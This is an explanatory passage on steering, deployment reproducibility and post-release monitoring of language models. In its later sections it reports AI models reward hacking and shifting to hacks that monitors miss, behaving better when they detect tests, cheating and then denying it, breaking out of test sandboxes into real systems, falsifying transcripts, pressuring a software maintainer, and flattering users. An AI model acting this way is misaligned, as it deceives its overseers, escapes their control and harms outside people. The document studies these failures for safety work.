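Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested the third use on three open models. They fine-tuned each on data that taught flattery or hallucination, which raised the level of the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. They then repeated the fine-tuning with the vector added at increasing strength. The table shows the level of the trait at the highest strength. It also shows the share of harmful requests on the HarmBench test that succeeded, both without steering and at the highest strength.

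| Model | Trait in the data | Trait after steering | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Flattery | 28% | 8% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Flattery | 60% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Flattery | 76% | 48% → 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70% | 91% → 6% |

Steering hardly affected general ability: MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 percentage points as steering strength increased, and the answers remained coherent. But it did not prevent the trait it targeted very well, especially hallucination. Hallucination steering reduced the success of harmful requests far more than it reduced hallucination, and a developer who measured only the trait and general ability would have missed the effect on harmful requests. Flattery steering affected harmful requests less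 than it affected flattery.

Much of the apparent gain in safety may come from reversing the harm done by fine-tuning on the hallucination data, which had made the models more willing to answer harmful requests. With flattery, the results varied by test. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no change on HarmBench, but on another test the share of unsafe requests it fully answered rose from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

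The side effects can be worse in reinforcement learning. Ward and colleagues tried preventative steering against reward hacking in their arithmetic game, using a vector computed from responses with and without hacks. It reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. On a separate programming test, the resulting models averaged 36%, down from 61% for the starting model. Models trained without any safeguard also fell, to 45%, so steering caused at most part of the decline.

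### When steering harms fluency or other behaviour

The directions for two traits can overlap in activation space. If readiness to refuse depends on h · u for some vector u, steering changes h · u by α(u · v), which is zero only if the two vectors are perpendicular. In the numerical example, suppose the second activation controls refusal. Subtracting half of v to reduce flattery raises that activation from 2 to 2.5, so the model also refuses more. Tang and colleagues think such an overlap may explain part of their results.

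Strong steering can also make the text incoherent, because it pushes the activations outside the range that later layers learned to process, so researchers usually limit α. For example, Vetter and colleagues looked for the strength that produced the most misalignment while making at most 10% of answers incoherent.

The limit depends on the model and the trait. When Tang and colleagues subtracted persona vectors from the original models during use, each trait fell below 6% and coherence usually stayed above 89%. But for hallucination in Llama, coherence dropped to 40% at the highest steering strength. These models had not been fine-tuned on bad data, so the low rates do not show that subtracting the vectors during use works better than preventative steering.

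Steering can also be a weak remedy for damage from earlier training. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) compared steering with a second round of fine-tuning, on harmless answers. The second round lowered the average misalignment score from 71 to 41, and steering lowered it by less.

### A feedback controller across the layers

Most methods choose α by trial and error and add the same vector regardless of what happens in later layers. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrow a standard tool from control engineering, the PID controller, to calculate the correction at each layer. The error r(k) is the difference at layer k between the average activations the researchers want and those they have. The correction is

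u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σⱼ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

where the sum runs over the layers so far, and the three constants K set the strength of each term.

The first, proportional term corrects the present error. Ordinary steering has only this term, which leaves a permanent error if something keeps pushing the activations away from the target. For example, if each layer adds 1 to the error and the correction removes half of the error present, the error settles at 2, where the correction removes as much as the layer adds. The second, integral term adds up past errors, so the correction grows until no error remains. It can overshoot, because the sum is still large when the error reaches zero. The third, derivative term responds to how quickly the error is changing and reduces the overshoot.

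Nguyen and colleagues observed this pattern in Qwen2.5-3B. With the proportional term alone, part of the initial error remained through the later layers. Adding the integral term removed the remaining error after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term made the overshoot much smaller. The full controller also outperformed existing steering methods in tests on image generators and on language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One of the language model tests was on toxic language.

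Unlike a thermostat, the controller measures its errors only on sample prompts, while the researchers are calculating the corrections. It does not check whether a particular answer has gone wrong. Its target is an average activation, which is only a proxy for the behaviour the researchers want. Removing the remaining error in the activations therefore helps only as far as the two sets of samples capture that behaviour.

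### Steering compared with prompting

A developer who wants less flattery can also write "do not flatter the user" in the system prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, report that steering methods often do worse than such instructions. To find out why, they measured the difference between a model's activations with and without the instruction at each token. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount at every token.

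They therefore let the strength depend on the activations at each token i:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α · ReLU(w · hᵢ + b) · v

The vector w and the number b determine which tokens to steer. If w · hᵢ + b is negative, token i is not steered, which should harm fluency less than steering every token. One way to train w and b is to make the steered activations match those produced by a prompt.

This method outperformed earlier steering methods on three benchmarks, particularly when only highly coherent answers counted. It also compared well with prompting on two of them, one of which tested persona traits. Prompting is still simpler for many purposes and needs no access to the activations. But a malicious instruction in the text a model reads can override a prompt, and some traits are hard to describe in one. For those cases, the results make steering a more serious alternative than it was with a constant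 vector.

### The dispute over training on internal readings

If a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) can detect a trait, a developer could reward the model for good readings. Goodfire made this kind of work central to its research in February 2026. Its *intentional design* compares current training to an extremely expensive lottery ticket, because developers understand so little about what a run will produce. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes Goodfire's aim as shaping what models learn during training and how they generalise.

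Its main published example, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), concerns hallucination. Probes were trained on the activations of Gemma 3 12B to imitate the judgements of a stronger model with web search. One probe finds factual claims in an answer and another estimates whether each is false. Gemma must then keep, retract or correct each suspicious claim, and other probes score the retractions and corrections to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. Computing the rewards for 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if the stronger model had judged everything.

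The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, mostly by inserting corrections into the answer. The corrections made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 percentage points of the reduction, and the corrections themselves accounted for another 13. Without monitoring or inserted corrections, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original model. Adding the same monitoring and corrections to the original model reduced hallucinations by around 30% without reinforcement learning.

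Critics object that training on a reading makes it less informative. Suppose a probe's reading is t + b, where t is how truthful an answer is and b is an irrelevant feature that the probe mistakes for truthfulness. Training to increase the reading will raise both if it can, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 might include a rise of only 0.2 in truthfulness. This matters more for internal readings than for most measures, because developers also use them to check whether training has worked. A model trained to produce good readings could pass that check even if the training had failed.

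Ward and colleagues' experiments support the general argument. In six small tasks, penalising the hacks that a monitor detected, or discarding the flagged examples, left models using almost only the kinds of hack the monitor missed. The monitors examined the models' outputs, so these experiments do not establish how quickly activation probes would fail.

To guard against this problem, Prasad and colleagues calculated the reward by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text. The new model therefore could not earn reward by changing its own activations while writing the same words. It could still learn to write text that misled the frozen copy, but the researchers found little sign of this. The new model made about as many factual claims as the original, so it had not simply become vague. The probes also selected good corrections equally well using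 either model's activations.

This is evidence that training on internal readings can work, at least for a while. The run lasted only 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the result. They also evaluated the model with largely the same set-up that produced the probes' training labels, so an error shared by the labels and the evaluation could have gone unnoticed, although they checked many of the labels by hand. Other papers are trying similar rewards, including *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026).

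A developer can reduce the risk by training on some probes and holding out others only for checking, which helps if the two sets make different mistakes. The held-out probes will also become somewhat less useful if she keeps retraining until they give a good result, but choosing among a few finished runs puts much less pressure on a measurement than using it in every update. Gradient routing is another compromise, because a monitor can determine which parameters learn from a response without making any response more rewarding.

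## Keeping the deployed system the same as the tested one

A model's answers depend on its parameters, the software that does the arithmetic, the chips it runs on and the text it receives. Any of these can change between a developer's tests and public use, so the deployed system can behave differently from the tested one even if their parameters are identical.

### Rounding and the number of requests

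Computers round the result of each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model computes each activation by adding up many products, often thousands, and its software can group them in many ways.

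At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. In practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why. The operations that produce a language model's output normally add numbers in a fixed order, and when the company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical. This is evidence against the common explanation that answers vary because a chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order.

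The company found that the main cause is the number of simultaneous requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. If it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. This changes the rounding, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

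Thinking Machines Lab sent a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A tiny change in the model's token scores can reverse the order of two closely matched tokens, and everything after that point may then differ.

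The company fixed this by rewriting the operations to group each sum the same way whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after one improvement.

Average scores can hide these differences. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The wording of the response changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. A developer can therefore trust an average from such a test more than any single answer. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a test may not refuse the same request on a busier server.

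### The price of identical answers

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, now have deterministic modes based on this remedy. Xin and colleagues found that these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, because they use one conservative method for each operation. Their own system, Detent, keeps the faster methods but fixes in advance the few settings that would otherwise depend on the batch. It took only 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. However, the best values depend on the traffic, and with values chosen for a different kind of traffic, one model took up to four times as long.

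Other researchers leave the fast operations unchanged. *CoRun* (2026) controls the size of the batches that those operations receive, and processed 15–324% more text per second than batch-invariant software. *LLM-42* (2026) rechecks tokens only for requests that need reproducible answers. In its tests of the batch-invariant approach, the system generated 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests, and adding one request that needed a reproducible answer cut the total to about 415.

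A deterministic mode may still fail on a particular model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores for every possible next token stayed bit-for-bit identical under different conditions. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, the modes of both programs produced mismatches in every kind of test. One test compared generating a text token by token with processing it all at once, and in one configuration only 5 of 384 comparisons matched. Qin and colleagues built a serving program with a machine-checked proof of determinism, which matched in all 5,488 comparisons but was slower than the standard modes.

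### When generation and training software disagree

Rounding differences can do more harm in reinforcement learning, where they affect the parameters. Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute the parameter updates with another. Both programs load the same parameters but round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update rule assumes that the responses were sampled from the probabilities it adjusts, but they were sampled from the first program's probabilities.

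The differences are usually tiny, but a few are large. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens to which the generating software gave a probability above 0.4 and the training software about 0.01, so such a token appears about 40 times as often as the training software's probability implies. One of them in a response could be enough to trigger a collapse, and filtering out these cases helped.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect of the mismatch by training a 30-billion-parameter model twice. One run used standard generation software, and the other used a version that matched the training software exactly. The standard run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The matched run reached a training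 reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534. This is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin a run that seems to be working for hundreds of steps. The loss spikes described earlier had other causes.

The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

k = p_train / p_gen

where p_train and p_gen are the probabilities from the training and generating software. A token with p_train = 0.01 and p_gen = 0.4 counts for only 0.025 of its normal weight. In the opposite case it counts 40 times, so a single token could dominate the update. Developers therefore cap k at a fixed value (truncation) or discard tokens or whole responses for which it is too large (masking).

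Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argue that these corrections leave a "deployment gap". They make the update correct for the model as the training software runs it, but users get the model as the generating software runs it. The researchers' alternative is to change the number format. Most developers use BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. In FP16, which also takes 16 bits, it is about 1.001, so rounding errors are smaller. (FP16 covers a narrower range of sizes, which is why BF16 replaced it for pretraining.)

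They compared the methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that a small model could already solve some of the time. In one of two training frameworks, uncorrected BF16 training peaked at 73% and then collapsed. Token-level truncation reached 82% before also collapsing. Masking whole responses was stable but slow and reached at most 95%, while FP16 reached 99%.

Later results weaken the case for FP16 as a complete solution. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on three mixture-of-experts models, the same type as Instella-MoE. FP16 improved the average score by less than 0.3 points over no correction. In these models a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert, so finer rounding reduces the mismatch but does not remove it. However, uncorrected training finished above the starting model in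 all three cases, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether FP16 can prevent a collapse.

Yu and colleagues propose a cap that depends on the token's probability p in the training software:

k ≤ 1 + λ(1 − p)

With the paper's setting of λ = 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.23 for one at 0.9. The same numerical disagreement changes k a lot for an unlikely token and hardly at all for a nearly certain one, so a fixed cap mostly limits unlikely tokens, even when nothing unusual has happened. The new cap gave the best average on all three models, 1.3 to 3.8 points above no correction. It beat the next-best method by 0.4 to 0.7 points, about as much as results varied between seeds.

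A different approach is to slow training when it seems about to become unstable. *Beyond Precision* (2026) lowers the learning rate when the average response suddenly becomes longer, which it found to be an early sign of instability.

Developers can also remove the mismatch entirely by making the two programs agree on every bit. When Xin and colleagues did this, a BF16 run remained stable where the standard run collapsed, though the stable run cost 1.18 times as much per token. Exact agreement may not be necessary for stability, since Thinking Machines Lab also had a smooth run with importance sampling. But it also closes the deployment gap if the developer serves the model with the same software and settings.

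### Three faults at Anthropic

Rounding differences occur even when software works correctly, but servers also have bugs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse on 29 August, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server.

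The second bug was a configuration error that sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. A few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third bug came from an attempt to fix a rounding problem. Two parts of the program that chose the next token worked at different precision, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With some combinations of model set-up and batch size, the shortcut could pick entirely the wrong tokens. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic does not say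 what share of requests the second and third bugs affected.

The company's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also too noisy. If a model answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly and a fault then ruins 0.8% of its answers, its expected score falls to 89.3%, but chance alone typically moves such a score by about a point. The symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

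Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software, and with a plan to run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. The plan matters because a test on a correctly configured server cannot detect a routing error elsewhere. The company also replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact method that is slightly less efficient.

### Compressed copies

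Many people run a compressed copy of a model on a laptop or phone. The most common compression method, 4-bit quantisation, rounds each parameter to one of 16 values, which makes the model about a quarter of its original size. People who make these copies often check that the model is still capable, but not that it still refuses the same requests.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small models with their compressed copies. On prompts designed to get around safety training, Llama 3.2 3B complied 45.0% of the time and its 4-bit copy 34.8%. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at recognising harm. An 8-bit copy showed no significant change. In another test, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. Here the change was in the opposite direction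 for Qwen2.5 3B, which continued with harmful content 18.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for its 4-bit copy.

Kaya added random errors as large as the rounding errors to test whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The average effect of the random errors was close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the estimated change in behaviour, so the particular pattern of errors matters. A different 4-bit format changed neither model's behaviour, so a developer cannot tell from the number of bits whether a copy is safe.

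General quality is also a poor guide to whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 45 compressed versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of those versions, text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Two of the nine were 4-bit copies of Llama 3.2 3B, the model that became more cautious in Kaya's test. The two studies used different compression methods and prompts, so their results don't conflict, but they mean that someone has to test each copy directly.

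### Prompts, tools, memory and the harness

A company that builds a product on a model usually adds its own system prompt, which can bring out behaviour that the developer's tests missed. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, a request for answers formatted as a Python string had this effect.

Tools change what information a model can use and what actions it can take. A search tool can supply facts that a developer filtered out of the training data, and a model with an email tool can send its bad output to other people. Memory saves text from one conversation and adds it to the prompt in later ones. The same model can therefore behave differently for two users, and a saved phrase may act as a cue that no test included.

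An agent also needs a harness, the program that calls the model repeatedly, carries out its tool requests and returns the results. The harness determines how long the agent can work, what it may access and when it must ask a person. If an agent has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, it has an 18% chance of making at least one in 20 steps and an 87% chance in 200, so a test that stops after 20 steps would greatly underestimate the risk of a product that allows 200. The harness also determines whether actions have real effects. In several incidents in 2026, misconfigured tests gave models access to real outside systems.

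### What a reproducible deployment would record and check

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s the seed for random sampling, M the model's code and parameters, D the serving software and hardware, T the settings fixed in advance, and B everything about the batch, including the other requests in it. A deployment is batch-invariant if changing B never changes the answer y. The operator then needs to record only the other five variables to reproduce an answer.

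For an agent, x must include everything the model read: the system prompt, the saved memories and the result of every tool call. The operator must store those results because a web page may have changed by the time anyone investigates. She also needs the harness version and its permissions, which determine what happened after each output.

She can then replay a sample of real requests at different levels of load and check that the outputs match bit for bit. This would make faults like Anthropic's third bug easier to find, because a server that used the same method at every batch size would fail on a given request either every time or never. But deterministic answers can be wrong, so she would still have to run behavioural tests on the servers and compressed copies that people use.

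Where exact agreement is impractical or impossible, as with a compressed copy, a tester can compare how often a behaviour occurs in the two systems on the same prompts. Individual answers are a poor guide. Kaya found that even the 8-bit copies changed the verdict on whether a reply was harmful for 3% to 10% of prompts, while the overall rate of harmful replies stayed almost the same. Comparing the original with such a nearly identical copy shows how many changed answers to expect when nothing important has changed.

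## Predicting, monitoring and correcting behaviour after release

A deployed system can surprise its developers even when it is bit-for-bit identical to the one they tested, because people use it far more than testers did and for tasks that no test covered. Developers therefore try to forecast a model's behaviour before release, monitor it afterwards and correct it when something goes wrong.

### Distribution shift and rare failures

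Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in training or testing and those in use. It can change how often a model fails even if the model itself stays the same. If requests fall into several kinds, the overall failure rate is

F = Σₖ wₖfₖ

where wₖ is the share of requests of kind k and fₖ is the failure rate for that kind. Suppose a model never fails on short questions but fails on 1% of long tasks. If long tasks make up 1% of the test, F is 1 in 10,000. If they make up 20% of real use, F is 1 in 500.

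Even without any shift, a test of ordinary size provides little evidence about rare failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could plausibly still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise this upper limit to about 1 in 630, and lowering it to 1 in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

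The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Rewording 100 situations 30 times each gives 3,000 prompts, but much less evidence than 3,000 different situations. In the example above, 3,000 test requests would include about 30 long tasks, and the model would have a 74% chance of completing all of them without a failure. If it did, the developer would conclude that the failure rate was at most 1 in 1,000, when the rate in use was twice that.

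### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Unlike a count of failures, this measure distinguishes a query that nearly produced a harmful answer from one that never would. They estimate it by sampling many responses to the same query, or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful text from the model's token probabilities.

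The highest elicitation probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. If Q(n) is the value that only one query in n reaches, then for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ c·n^(−k)

The constants c and k come from a fit to the ten highest values in the evaluation. The formula has some support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4, with a tenfold increase in queries. The formula extends this pattern, so it forecasts a 1 in 100 chance for the top query in 10,000 and a 1 in 10 chance for the top query in 100,000.

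The researchers tested this method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. From as few as 100 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

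A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. But such a forecast would still alert a developer whose evaluation had found no failures. She can also use the individual probabilities to calculate the combined risk, which can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86%.

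Jones and colleagues assume that the queries a model receives after release come from the same distribution as those in the evaluation, and they did not study what happens otherwise. The distributions can differ because attackers adapt to the model and other users find new uses for it. The researchers suggest repeating the forecast after release with real queries, which would partly address this problem.

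### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tries to reduce distribution shift by testing each new model on conversations that people had with an earlier one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from users who let the company use their data, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model wrote the next response, and another model graded the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed content and deceiving the user about tools. The team used the rate of each kind to forecast its rate after release, then checked the forecasts with the same graders.

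The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, and replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. A test of prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models predicted the direction in seven.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the results, although it had updated the method after the model's release. In 11 of the 20 categories, replay was more accurate than assuming the rate would not change, but it was no better on average. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, replay was more accurate in 8. These categories matter most to developers, but developers can't know beforehand which ones they will be.

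The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of their large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replay was also good at finding new behaviours. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit would have found it before the model's release.

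Replay is hardest for agents, because a tool's response depends on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

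People outside OpenAI can make similar but less accurate forecasts using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts using OpenAI's recent private data.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* presents replay as a supplement to targeted tests and red teaming in the company's safety review. This is sensible, because replay can miss rare failures, like any other sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

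### When a model recognises a test

Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model detects 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 2% of undetected tests and 2% of real tasks. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is then 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

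Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether each of a set of transcripts came from a test or from real use. It classified 99–100% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one while it works. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 26.8% of evaluations for scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims), 1.2% of evaluations for reward hacking and 0.018% of real conversations. It may have thought it was being tested more often than this, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6 that a model doesn't always write down what it notices.

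### Monitoring outputs, reasoning and activations

Because forecasts miss some behaviour, developers also monitor models in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. That evidence includes the system's outputs, actions, written reasoning and activations.

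Anthropic has Claude check its conversations for misuse by users. After each response, a short instruction has the model report whether the conversation involved a harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

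If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 conversations in a million, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 10,000 others. Reviewers would therefore depend heavily on the urgency scores. Some of the 10,000 might be misuse that the classifier had missed, and Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify. Self-assessment is less suited to detecting misbehaviour by the model itself, since the model would be judging its own behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks in tests by the AI Security Institute in July 2026, and that most denied it when asked.

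Written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitor was not running. OpenAI made this claim after the event, so it is weaker evidence than an actual alarm, but the incident shows that a monitor has to cover internal tests as well as public use.

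An agent may also be able to alter the written reasoning that investigators use as evidence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, using about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out having missed better forgeries. The investigators also could not question the main model, because OpenAI said it was no longer available. A developer who wants to find out why a model misbehaved should keep a working copy of it.

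Recent models also reveal less in their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings are more credible because they come from the companies that built the models, which would benefit from reporting the opposite. A reasoning monitor that worked on one model may therefore miss more on the next, though the findings do not show that written reasoning has become useless.

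Monitors that read activations could help fill this gap. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it in real time. However, Lindsey says the tools Anthropic's production monitors use to translate activations into text are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Combining monitors helps only to the extent that they miss different failures. If two monitors each miss 20% of failures independently, together they miss 4%. If both miss the same unusual cases, together they still miss 20%.

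### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more flattering. The model began to endorse users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI withdrew the update later that month. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the update had done well in the standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery and decided to go ahead.

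OpenAI initially thought that several changes had together caused the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been limiting flattery. The company changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add tests for flattery and allow personality or honesty problems to block a release.

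The flattery was common, so the statistics of rare events do not explain this failure. The trial measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery, so a larger trial would probably have given the same misleading result. The expert testers came closest to predicting the problem, but their doubts were harder to evaluate than a numerical score.

### Agents that left their tests

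On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later disclosed a fourth. The tests ran without the models' usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured environment gave the models internet access. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. A model can therefore also cause harm when it mistakes real use for a test.

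Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's tests, so its evaluations had detected the tendencies but had not predicted the incidents. Better isolation can prevent this kind of accident without changing the model, but correcting the faults would require further training.

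The AI Security Institute had an incident that is not among Anthropic's four. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Agents built on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions online in the institute's tests, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

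Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident. The institute's separate study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), replayed the scenario with changes. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said the attack would be harmful. Asking a model what it thinks of an action may therefore be a poor way to predict whether it will take that action. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

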